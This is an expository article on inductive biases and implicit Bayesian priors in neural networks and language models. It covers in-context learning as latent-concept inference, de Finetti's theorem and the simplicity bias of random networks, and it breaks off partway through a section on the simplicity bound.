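# Understanding trained neural networks through their inductive biases and implicit probabilistic beliefs

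## What inductive biases and implicit beliefs are

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples, but the examples do not determine its outputs on other inputs. Whatever determines those outputs is called inductive bias. Researchers also describe networks, particularly language models, as if they assigned probabilities to facts they cannot observe. They try to work out what those probabilities are and whether anything inside the network corresponds to them. The two lines of research share much of their mathematics because probability theory is a standard way to write down what a learner assumes before it has seen any data.

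Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, trained several types of network on a single example, an input of forty a's paired with forty b's. At least two rules fit this example. The network could write as many b's as there are a's, or write forty b's whatever the input. They then tested the networks on inputs of thirty to fifty a's, repeating the training 100 times for each type with different random seeds. LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal memory as they go, followed the counting rule perfectly in 99 or 100 of the runs, depending on the version. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, wrote forty b's whatever the input in more than 97% of runs.

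Performance on the training example could not have revealed this difference. Knowing it lets us predict what each network will do with the next input and narrows down what each can be computing. In the LSTM, something must vary with the length of the input and control where the output stops. In the transformer, a stored output would be enough. The test does not show how either network computes its output.

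The preference also depended on the length of the training example, so the claim that LSTMs count holds only within a range of conditions. When Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained on ten a's instead of forty, none of the LSTMs counted, and most followed neither rule perfectly. To compare the rules in such cases, they trained the network on the outputs each rule prescribes, one at a time, and summed −log p in nats, where p is the probability the network assigned to each output before training on it. The network favours the rule with the lower total. For the simpler LSTM trained on forty a's, the total was 0.01 nats for counting and 97.51 for memorisation. With ten a's, it was 88.27 for counting and 48.67 for memorisation.

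Similarly, according to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a network that fits a numerical curve keeps applying, beyond the range of its training data, whatever piece of the function it had reached at the edge. This piece is either a straight line or a flat constant, depending on the network's form. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares models that have indistinguishable training error on a sine wave and differ only in how they encode the input. Encoding x as (sin x, cos x) places points outside the training range on the same circle as points inside it, so the model no longer has to extrapolate. The paper also proves that when noise dominates, no test inside the training range can distinguish the candidate models.

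### Why every learner has an inductive bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave inductive bias a formal definition, which *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) restates. Let D be the training data, x a new input and A(x, D) the learner's prediction. The inductive bias is a minimal set of assumptions B from which, together with D and x, the prediction follows by logic:

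(B ∧ D ∧ x) ⊢ A(x, D)

The bias B is the missing premise of an argument. For the LSTM above, B would have to include something like "the output is as long as the input". Few people can write out such premises for a large network, so most research uses a looser definition, in which inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that a learner cannot avoid having an inductive bias by letting the data decide. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with someone who predicts each morning, from the previous mornings alone, whether their oatmeal will be tasty. Three mornings allow eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Whichever rule is used, one outcome each morning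 makes it right and the other makes it wrong, so each history produces a different pattern of hits and misses. Every rule therefore makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over all eight histories, every rule is wrong half the time, whether it predicts that past outcomes will continue or reverse.

Wolpert took the No Free Lunch theorems to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald disagree because the average treats all histories as equally probable. The past then carries no information about the future, so averaging this way assumes from the outset that learning is impossible. Even if they are right, any procedure that takes only data and returns conclusions must favour some histories over others. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*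 (2020) applies this point to scientists, whose trust in cross-validation (judging a model on data held back from its training) must correspond to some bias about which functions the world is likely to contain.

Real-world data seem well suited to learning. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure the structure in data by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Random data hardly ever have such structure, since at most one in 512 random bit strings can be produced by a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. By contrast, the labels in real datasets compress heavily. Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks also favour simple data, and that this match explains why one architecture can do well on so many problems.

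The ability to fit data would not alone explain why networks generalise. Networks can approximate practically any function, but *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that histograms can too, and nobody expects a histogram to generalise like a network.

### Priors, likelihoods and posteriors

Bayes' rule provides a way to state a learner's assumptions as numbers. Suppose a commuter moves to a new town. The local train line is either good, with a late train one day in ten, or bad, with a late train one day in two. From what friends have told her, she thinks it 80% likely that the line is good. Her probabilities of 80% and 20% are her prior, a distribution over hypotheses before the data in question are seen. On the first morning the train is late. The likelihood is the probability of that observation if a given hypothesis is true: 0.1 for a good line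 and 0.5 for a bad one. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

The products are 0.08 and 0.10, so the posterior is 44% for a good line and 56% for a bad one. To forecast whether the next morning's train will be late, she averages the two hypotheses' predictions using these weights, which gives 0.44 × 0.1 + 0.56 × 0.5, or about 32%. This weighted average is the posterior predictive distribution. Before the late train, her forecast would have been 18%.

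A second commuter who started at 50:50 would forecast a late train with a probability of 43% after the same morning. The two commuters have seen the same data, so their forecasts differ only because their priors do. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) notes that an inductive bias in a Bayesian model is usually expressed through the prior.

Someone who heard the 43% forecast and knew how often good and bad lines run late could also work backwards to the 50:50 prior. Researchers similarly compute a network's implicit prior, which is the prior that would make a Bayesian learner behave as the network does, whether or not the network stores it. For comparison, they often build an ideal Bayesian observer, an explicit model that applies Bayes' rule exactly to the same task. De Finetti's theorem gives conditions under which a predictor can be described as having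 a prior.

However, a single forecast cannot distinguish an unusual prior from an unusual likelihood. A third commuter might share the first one's prior of 80:20 but think that bad lines run late 64% of the time. After one late train, she too would forecast 43%. Anyone who recovers a prior from behaviour therefore has to assume the likelihood or test it separately.

### Networks and language models

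In a simple layered network, each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer's units by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a non-linear function to produce its activation. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations still change with the input. Training usually uses gradient descent, which calculates how the loss, a measure of error, would change with each weight and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

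A single-layer neural network can apply Bayes' rule exactly. *Bayesian models and neural networks*, by Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, works through the case of objects that belong to one of two classes and have several yes-or-no features, which are independent of each other within a class. The log posterior odds then equal the log prior odds plus one term for each feature, which is the log of the ratio of the probabilities of that feature's value in the two classes. The network also computes a sum, a constant plus the weighted inputs, and applies the sigmoid function, which turns log odds into a probability. With suitable weights, the output is the posterior probability. The constant combines the prior odds with contributions from all the features, so one can't recover the prior from it without further information.

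A language model is a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Good predictions require inferences about what the text describes. For some kinds of data, a predictor needs to retain only a posterior distribution over the hidden process that generates the text, which is one theoretical reason to look for such distributions inside language models. When the hidden state changes over time, researchers call the current posterior a belief state.

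Fine-tuning adapts a trained model by continuing its training on another, usually smaller, dataset, which changes the weights. In in-context learning, the model adjusts its predictions to examples in its prompt without changing its weights. In a transformer, this adjustment takes place in the activations, particularly in the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer adds its output to.

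### Four things that share a name

Writers use "inductive bias" and "prior" for several different things. *From Priors to Predictions* (2025), for example, applies "inductive bias" within a few sentences both to the priors of Bayesian models of human thought and to constraints that engineers build into a network's architecture. At least four meanings need to be kept separate, because evidence about one is often of little use for judging the others.

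The most basic inductive bias is that of an architecture together with its training procedure, before the network has learned anything. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across an image, so it recognises a pattern wherever it appears. Weight decay, a common training technique, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Griffiths and colleagues show that this amounts to searching for the most probable weights under a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior centred on zero. In special cases, stopping training early has the same effect, and the penalty on large weights weakens in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps.

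Researchers study this kind of bias through mathematical theory and by sampling networks with random weights. Uniformly random weights produce a very uneven distribution over functions, and *Deep lifts* (2026) cites evidence that this accounts for a significant part of the bias of ordinary training. It also cites a limit to this explanation, which is that in some settings widening a network helps when it is trained by gradient descent but not when it is found by random search. Comparisons between architectures remain crude. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) argues that the field lacks descriptors for architectures, so researchers have to try each one out.

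Training changes the bias a network brings to new tasks, because its weights then reflect earlier data. Meta-learning illustrates this most clearly. It tunes a network's starting weights so that the network can learn each of many related tasks in a few steps of gradient descent. Griffiths and colleagues explain that, under certain conditions, these starting weights act as the mean of a Gaussian prior for the next task. They describe an experiment by McCoy and others with artificial languages modelled on the syllables of human ones. Networks with meta-learned starting weights could learn features of a language that were absent from their training set, whereas networks with random starting weights could not. Researchers measure this bias by adapting a trained network to small datasets and examining how it extrapolates, as in the inductive bias probe.

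The third meaning is an implicit prior, the prior that best accounts for a trained network's answers. Researchers infer it by questioning the network without training it further. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) treats this as an inverse problem, inferring causes from effects, and recovers stable priors from answers to BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. It presents the recovered distribution as the source of the bias scores, but the method can't establish this, because a prior fitted to answers is a compact description of them and the network may produce them in some other way. A related approach leaves the prior unspecified and checks whether the network's predictions change with new data as Bayes' rule requires.

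Finally, a network's activations may encode a probability distribution. Researchers usually test for this with a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a quantity, such as the posterior probability of some hidden state, from the activations. Probe results can be misleading. *Representation biases* (2025) warns that learned representations can encode some features strongly and others only weakly, so the most visible features are not necessarily the most important to the computation. A network can also encode a quantity without using it. In the models that *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examines, a probe could still read a belief from the upper layers, but changing it there did not steer the model's recommendation. To show that a network uses what it encodes, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change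 the activations and observe how the output responds.

### Studying networks as cognitive scientists study minds

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before language models existed, and many of them address it with a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr. A cash register illustrates the scheme (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). The computational level describes the problem the machine solves, which is addition. The algorithmic level describes how it represents numbers and what steps it takes. It might use decimal digits and carry the tens, or it might work in binary. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps, which could be gears or silicon. Two registers can both do addition while using different algorithms and different parts.

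In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply the scheme to language models. The group includes Thomas Griffiths, a Princeton psychologist who has spent much of his career building Bayesian models of human thought. They argue that cognitive scientists have spent some seventy years studying a system whose workings nobody designed or fully understands, and that AI researchers now have such systems too. AI researchers often cannot see the weights, because companies keep them private. But networks are easier to study than brains in one way, because people chose the training objective and know exactly what it is.

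McCoy and colleagues start their research programme from the model's training objective. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" far more often. When it had to decode a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% if the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words. Other models have long since overtaken GPT-4, but the reasoning does not depend on these percentages, because the researchers worked out where to look for errors from the training objective alone.

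Other parts of the programme use Bayesian models directly. Griffiths and colleagues recovered GPT-4's implicit priors about how long things last or how large they grow, and Zhu and Griffiths extended the work with iterated learning, a procedure psychologists had developed for sampling people's priors. Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether GPT-4's probability judgements were coherent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to one, but GPT-4's judgements deviated from this and similar identities in systematic ways that resembled human errors.

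Ku and colleagues borrow from experimental psychology to study the algorithmic level. When asked which of two names goes with words such as "home" and "salary", GPT-4 tended to match Julia with home and Ben with salary, although it gave cautious answers to direct questions about women and management. For the implementation level, they point to activation patching, which replaces the activations at one location in a network to test what that location does.

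In this scheme, the biases of architectures and trained learners and the implicit priors behind answers are all computational-level descriptions, because they describe which conclusions a network draws from which data. A claim that activations encode a distribution belongs at a lower level, but which one is a matter of preference. He and colleagues list decoding under algorithms, while Ku and colleagues put it under implementation and concede that neural networks blur the line between the two.

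### The "as if" objection

A Bayesian description may fit a network's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about its mechanism. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model can match human behaviour at the computational level while relying on quite different representations and algorithms from those people use. The same argument applies when a Bayesian model is proposed as an explanation of a network.

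A learner's outputs don't always show whether it stores a prior. For example, one learner might store a Gaussian prior over its weights and calculate the most probable weights given the data, while another runs gradient descent and stops early, after a fixed number of steps. In the special cases where these procedures are equivalent, both learners give the same output for every input, even though only the first stores a prior.

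Ku and colleagues accept that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They argue that a Bayesian model can still be useful, even if a system only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because the model gives the ideal solution, and departures from it show what remains to be explained at lower levels of analysis. Anyone who wants to know what a network will do next can use a description that predicts well, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour.

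In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a latent belief for each model and tested how well it predicted the model's outputs. The description was useful for highly capable models, and predictability generally rose with capability. This supports using beliefs to predict what models do, but it does not show that the models store or update anything like a probability. It also does not guarantee that the predictions will hold in situations unlike those tested, just as the perfect agreement between the LSTM and the transformer on an input of forty a's did not guarantee that they would agree on other inputs.

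## Theory: when a predictor can be described as holding a prior

A network that learns only to predict the next item in a sequence can make the same forecasts as someone who applies Bayes' rule. Suppose a rail company keeps records for one line in each of 1,000 towns, with good and bad lines in the proportions the first commuter assumed. On the 800 good lines, one train in ten is late, and on the 200 bad lines, one in two is. On the first morning, trains run late on 80 good lines and 100 bad ones. The next morning, trains are late again on 8 of those good lines and 50 of those bad ones. A late train therefore follows a late train in 58 of 180 cases, or 32%, which is the forecast the commuter reached by updating her prior. A network could learn this figure from the records alone, even if the lines are not labeled good or bad.

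### Why log loss leads to Bayes' rule

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derive the general result. The training data come from a set of sources, such as train lines or dice. For each training sequence, the experimenter picks a source θ with probability P(θ), and the source generates a sequence x with probability P(x | θ). The network sees the sequence but not the source. It gives each item a probability π(xₜ | x₍<t₎) based on the items before it, and the product of these is π(x), its probability for the whole sequence. The log loss is −log π(x), which is large when the network gave a low probability to what happened. Averaged over sources and sequences, the loss is

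L(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) [−log π(x)]

Because π(x) does not depend on θ, we can sum over the sources first. Let P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ), the probability of the sequence under the whole mixture. The loss then becomes

L(π) = −Σ_x P(x) log π(x) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ π)

The entropy H(P) is the unpredictability of the data, which no network can reduce. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(x) log [P(x) / π(x)]. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so the loss reaches its minimum only when π(x) = P(x) for every sequence. To get the prediction for the next item, we divide the probability of the longer sequence by that of the shorter one:

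π(xₜ | x₍<t₎) = P(x₍≤t₎) / P(x₍<t₎) = Σ_θ P(θ | x₍<t₎) P(xₜ | θ, x₍<t₎)

The right-hand side is the posterior predictive distribution. Bayes' rule is implicit in the data, because a sequence that starts with a late train is more likely to have come from a bad line. Ortega and colleagues call such data "Bayes-filtered". The training procedure contains no explicit instruction to compute a posterior.

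The KL term measures how far a real network falls short of the ideal predictor. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) calls it expected excess log loss. Even the ideal predictor has some extra log loss because it doesn't know the source, but *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) shows that its total log loss exceeds that of the best single source by at most log(1/w), where w is that source's prior probability. On a bad line w is 0.2, so the extra loss is at most log 5, or about 1.6 nats, over any number of mornings.

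The derivation holds only in the ideal limit of sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimisation (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026, *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*). With a finite training set, according to *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), the loss is lowest when the network reproduces the frequencies of the training sequences. Such a network would give zero probability to every sequence it had not seen. Real networks generalise to new sequences, so something other than the training loss must be responsible.

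### Departures from the training prior

If a network reached the ideal minimum, its implicit prior would be the P(θ) of its training data. An LSTM and a transformer that both reached this minimum would make identical predictions for every sequence that the data could contain. A network's own inductive bias therefore shows where its predictions differ from the posterior predictive distribution. It can also show on sequences that never occur in training, because the loss does not constrain the network's predictions for them.

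Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, produced such departures in a setting where they could calculate the ideal. Each of their tasks had a hidden list of eight weights. A target was the weighted sum of eight inputs plus some noise, and a transformer saw up to 16 pairs of inputs and targets, predicting each target from the pairs before it. The researchers drew a fixed number of weight lists from a Gaussian distribution and trained the network on these tasks only. (They used squared error instead of log loss, so the ideal prediction was the mean of the posterior predictive distribution.)

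The transformer was compared with two ideal Bayesian observers. The first had a prior over only the training tasks, which gives the lowest possible training loss. The second had the full Gaussian prior. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first observer and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks it moved towards the second, even though this meant a higher training loss. Training on more sequences per task brought the transformer closer to the first observer when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to the second when it was above.

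The training distribution cannot explain why a network would act as if it expected tasks that were not in its training data. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, while more layers or larger embeddings raised it. This behavior therefore depends at least partly on the network and how it was trained.

Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that it can be Bayesian under different assumptions. They treat training itself as inference between two predictors, a memorising one with a prior over the training tasks and a generalising one with the full prior. After N training steps on D tasks, the log odds in favour of memorising are

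η = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

Here ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss. The second term penalises its greater complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so its penalty grows with D. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the loss term and the network generalises. The loss term grows with N, and with a moderate number of tasks it eventually outweighs the penalty and the network switches to memorising.

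The researchers fitted only α, β and γ, then averaged the two predictors, weighted by the resulting odds. This average closely matched the transformers' predictions, with a mean R² of 0.97 for regression. It also led the researchers to dispute part of the earlier result from Raventós and colleagues, who had reported that, with many tasks, a transformer only moves closer to the generalising predictor during training. In a task about drawing balls from urns, the researchers' transformer drifted slowly towards memorising as training went on, even with many tasks.

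One can describe almost any predictor as Bayesian by choosing a prior to suit it, so we learn little from that description alone. The stronger evidence is that a model with three fitted parameters predicts behaviour under many training conditions, including some not used for fitting. But the researchers assumed the preference for simplicity, and general-purpose compression may be a poor measure of what is simple for a transformer. They also fitted the model only to sequences from the training tasks, so its predictions for new tasks are untested.

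### In-context learning as inference of a latent concept

The researchers chose the sources in these experiments, but a language model's training text comes without a list of sources, so the derivation leaves open what θ is. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that θ is a latent concept shared across a whole document, such as the usual structure of a short biography. They wanted to explain how a model trained only on documents can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt.

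In their account, each document starts with a concept drawn from a prior. A hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each, then generates the text. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between states. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far, and its ideal prediction averages over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

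Suppose a prompt pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie". The posterior should then put more weight on biographies in which a nationality follows the name, which makes "Polish" the likely continuation.

The difficulty is that prompts do not look like training text. In a biography an occupation might come after the nationality, but in the prompt another name does. Such jumps are improbable under the right concept, so they could count as evidence against it. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept, θ*, still wins if the examples are informative enough. After n examples, the data have multiplied the weight of a rival concept θ, relative to θ*, by exp(n · rₙ(θ)), where rₙ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. The rival's weight vanishes if rₙ settles at a negative value, which happens when

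Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left-hand side adds up how strongly each token in an example distinguishes θ* from θ. The right-hand side bounds the misleading evidence from the start of each example and from the separator between examples. If an example provides 3 nats of evidence for θ* and the misleading evidence is at most 2 nats, each example contributes at least 1 net nat. After five examples, the weight of θ relative to θ* will typically have fallen by a factor of about 150 or more. Longer examples help because they add only to the left-hand side. With enough examples, the model's most probable answer is the right one for the task. The theorem covers only this top answer, so the model's probabilities could still be wrong.

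The proof needs several assumptions:

- The network fits the training distribution exactly.
- Each document has one concept, and the prompt's concept is among those that the training data contain.
- The separator marks the end of an example unambiguously and is not much more common under one concept than another.
- The first hidden state of a prompt example has nearly the same distribution as a state that follows a separator in training text.
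- Under the right concept, every hidden state can follow every other with at least some minimum probability.

Natural text breaks or strains all of these assumptions. Articles change subject halfway through, and people give models tasks that no document contained. Line breaks, a common separator, are far more frequent in poems and computer code than in essays. Grammar makes many transitions nearly impossible, and the error terms grow as the minimum probabilities shrink. If the rarest starting state has a probability of one in 1,000, ε_start alone is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

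Xie and colleagues also ran experiments on GINC, an artificial dataset generated from five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs both learned from examples in the prompt, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. A transformer failed to learn in context when its training data had only one concept or had random transitions. A transformer trained on the five concepts also failed on prompts from other concepts, as one would expect if its prior covered only those five. The regression transformers began to handle new tasks only when trained on far more than five, but the two settings differ too much for a direct comparison.

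Reordering the four examples in a prompt changed a transformer's accuracy by 10–40%. Even an exact Bayesian predictor could be sensitive to their order, because the examples depend on each other under the training distribution. The difference between architectures is clearer evidence of the networks' own biases. On one version of the dataset, an LSTM and a 16-layer transformer had almost the same loss on held-out documents, 1.35 and 1.33, but the LSTM answered 95.8% of prompts correctly and the transformer 84.7%. Prompts are so improbable under the training distribution that two networks can predict documents about equally well and still make different predictions on prompts.

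### De Finetti's theorem

All these arguments start from a known or assumed mixture. A researcher who studies a finished network has the opposite problem. She has its predictions and wants to know whether they correspond to any prior at all. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti solved this problem around 1930 for exchangeable sequences, which have the same probability in whatever order their items come:

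P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x_σ(1), …, x_σ(n)) for every length n and every reordering σ

For coin flips, this means that the probability of a sequence depends only on the numbers of heads and tails, so two heads and a tail are equally probable in all three orders. Exchangeable observations need not be independent. The train records are exchangeable, for example, but one late train makes another more likely.

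De Finetti's theorem states that if an infinite sequence of heads and tails is exchangeable, there is exactly one distribution μ over numbers θ between 0 and 1 such that every sequence of n flips with k heads has the probability

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ)

A Bayesian would use the same formula if she thought the coin had a fixed but unknown chance θ of landing heads and her prior over θ was μ. As before, dividing the probability of a longer sequence by that of a shorter one gives the posterior predictive distribution. Anyone whose predictions are exchangeable therefore predicts as if they had a prior. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) concludes that priors are more than a mathematical convenience, since they follow from modelling θ as a hidden variable. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and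 Holmes, 2024) points out that, conversely, a Bayesian model that treats observations as independent given θ always produces exchangeable predictions.

The prior over θ is the distribution that the predictor implies for the fraction of heads in N flips as N grows without limit. If K of the N flips are heads, exchangeability makes every arrangement of those heads equally probable, so the first few flips are like balls drawn without replacement from an urn with K balls marked heads and N − K marked tails. When N is very large, removing a few balls hardly changes the proportions, so the draws behave like independent flips of a coin with θ = K/N.

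The theorem requires sequences that could go on forever. Suppose a predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip and is then certain that the second flip will be the opposite. Its predictions for two flips are exchangeable, because heads then tails has the same probability as tails then heads, one half. But no prior can reproduce them, because ruling out two heads requires θ to be 0, while ruling out two tails requires it to be 1. Since networks can process only limited context, the theorem applies to them at best approximately.

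*Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) notes that trained transformers produce sequences that are only approximately exchangeable. A weaker condition, the martingale property, is enough to guarantee a prior in the limit of long sequences. For sequences in which each item depends on the one before, Aswadi and colleagues rely on an extension of de Finetti's theorem that Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1980. The extension applies when a sequence's probability depends only on its first item and on how often each item follows another, provided that every item keeps recurring. The predictor then acts as if it had a prior over tables of transition probabilities.

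Ordinary text meets neither condition, because reordering the words in a sentence changes its meaning. *Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) argues that the theorem may still be a reasonable guide to some aspects of a document, such as its mix of topics, which depends little on word order.

### How much a few predictions reveal

Suppose a network's predictions are exchangeable, and it gives heads a probability of 0.5 before any flips and 0.6 after one head. To recover its prior over the coin's probability of heads, a researcher might start with the Beta family, a two-parameter set of distributions between 0 and 1. After h heads and t tails, a Beta(a, b) prior predicts heads with probability (a + h) / (a + b + h + t). The first prediction requires a = b. The second requires (a + 1) / (2a + 1) = 0.6, so a = 2. The recovered prior is Beta(2, 2), a broad distribution with a single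 peak at 0.5.

A very different prior, with half its mass at 0.276 and half at 0.724, fits just as well. It would suit someone who is sure the coin is biased but has no idea which way.

| Flips so far | Beta(2,2) | Half at 0.276, half at 0.724 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 head | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 heads | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 heads | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| 10 heads | 0.857 | 0.724 |

If the researcher tested Beta(2,2) by checking the prediction after two heads, she would find perfect agreement but could still be wrong about the prior. Beta(2,2) assigns a 30% probability to θ lying between 0.4 and 0.6, while the other prior assigns zero.

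The two priors give the same first three predictions because each prediction along a run of heads depends on only one more moment of the prior. The probability of n heads in a row is the product of the network's first n predictions, and it equals the average of θⁿ, which is the prior's nth moment. For both priors the first three moments are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The fourth is 0.143 for Beta(2,2) and 0.140 for the two-point prior. Other sequences of the same length add no information, since exchangeability lets us calculate their probabilities from the same moments. The probability of a head followed by a tail, for example, is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. So n predictions along a run of heads determine only the first n moments, which many priors usually share. In this example the third prediction doesn't test the Beta family, because any prior symmetric around 0.5 that fits the first two predictions must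 give 0.667 for the third.

An infinite list of predictions would determine the prior uniquely, but in practice a network's errors can easily hide a gap like the one between 0.714 and 0.700. Falck and colleagues point out that the distribution over θ can be identified from whole sequences sampled from the model instead of single predictions. Aswadi and colleagues sample such sequences with a method called predictive Monte Carlo. They start from an empty prompt, sample a flip from the network's prediction, add it to the prompt and repeat. By the urn argument, the fraction of heads in a long run is approximately one draw from the implicit prior. In the coin example, the fractions from many runs would form a single hump under Beta(2,2) and two clusters under the other prior.

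To test the method, Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on coins whose θ came from a uniform prior, Beta(1,1). Runs from an empty prompt closely recovered this prior, and runs from a prompt containing 5 ones and 27 zeros matched the exact posterior, Beta(6,28). Because two posteriors with the same mean can give identical point predictions, they also looked for the shift from memorising to generalising in the recovered posteriors, and found it there too. But when they trained a transformer on eight regression tasks and gave it a prompt from a new task, the recovered posterior matched neither ideal observer. They could not tell whether the network departed from both or its outputs were not exchangeable enough for the method to work.

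### Prior, likelihood and computation

Like the commuters' single forecast, a complete set of predictions determines a prior only if the likelihood is specified. The coin calculations assumed that the flips are independent given θ, but an urn can produce the same predictions. The urn starts with two balls marked heads and two marked tails, and each ball drawn at random is returned with a new one of the same kind. After h heads in n draws, the probability of heads is (2 + h) / (4 + n), as under Beta(2,2). The urn's rules are known, so they form a single hypothesis with a prior probability of 1, and the influence of earlier draws on later ones belongs entirely to the likelihood. The same predictor could be uncertain about a fixed coin or certain about a process that changes with every draw, and no sequence of outcomes can distinguish the two.

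The account by Xie and colleagues allows the same freedom. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) points out that one can merge the hidden Markov models for a finite number of tasks into a single large model. The prior over concepts then becomes part of the distribution over that model's starting states.

This matters little in experiments with artificial data, because the researchers chose the likelihood when they generated the sequences, but nobody chose a likelihood for the text used to train a language model.

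De Finetti's theorem does not remove the "as if" objection either, because it does not restrict how a predictor works. Ortega and colleagues argue that a trained network's memory tracks sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep all the data's information about θ. For a coin, the numbers of heads and tails are sufficient. A network could calculate the Beta(2,2) predictions from these counts without representing a distribution.

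## Sampling random networks to measure the bias towards simple functions

The priors discussed so far came from the training data or from a trained network's predictions. A network also has a prior before it has seen any data. Training usually starts from random weights, and each setting of the weights determines a function that the network computes. If random weights produce one function far more often than another, the architecture is biased towards that function, and training may preserve the bias. The physicist Ard Louis and his group at Oxford have spent several years measuring this prior and testing how much of it remains after training.

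### Estimating the prior

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a network whose behaviour they could write down completely. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one binary output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so a list of 128 outputs describes the whole function. There are 2¹²⁸ such lists, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can produce almost all of them.

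The prior P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights θ computes the function f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[the network with weights θ computes f] P(θ) dθ

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers estimated P(f) by drawing random weights up to ten billion times, recording the 128 outputs each time, and counting how often each function came up.

The same functions kept recurring in ten billion draws. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would have been less than one in 10¹⁸. Probability was roughly inversely proportional to rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1/(89r), which is about 1% for the most common function and 0.01% for the hundredth. Drawing the weights from a different distribution hardly changed this relationship.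 If the law holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but most of this range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws can't measure probabilities much below one in ten billion.

### Complexity and the simplicity bound

The common functions were also simple. No procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues approximated it with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is based on the same idea as zip compression. The measure splits the string of 128 outputs into patterns that have not appeared earlier in the string and scores complexity by the number of patterns. A string of 128 zeros scores very low and a string of coin flips scores high.

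The researchers had expected this relationship because of a result in algorithmic information theory, the study of how far computer programs can compress data. If K(f) is the approximate complexity of f, then

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

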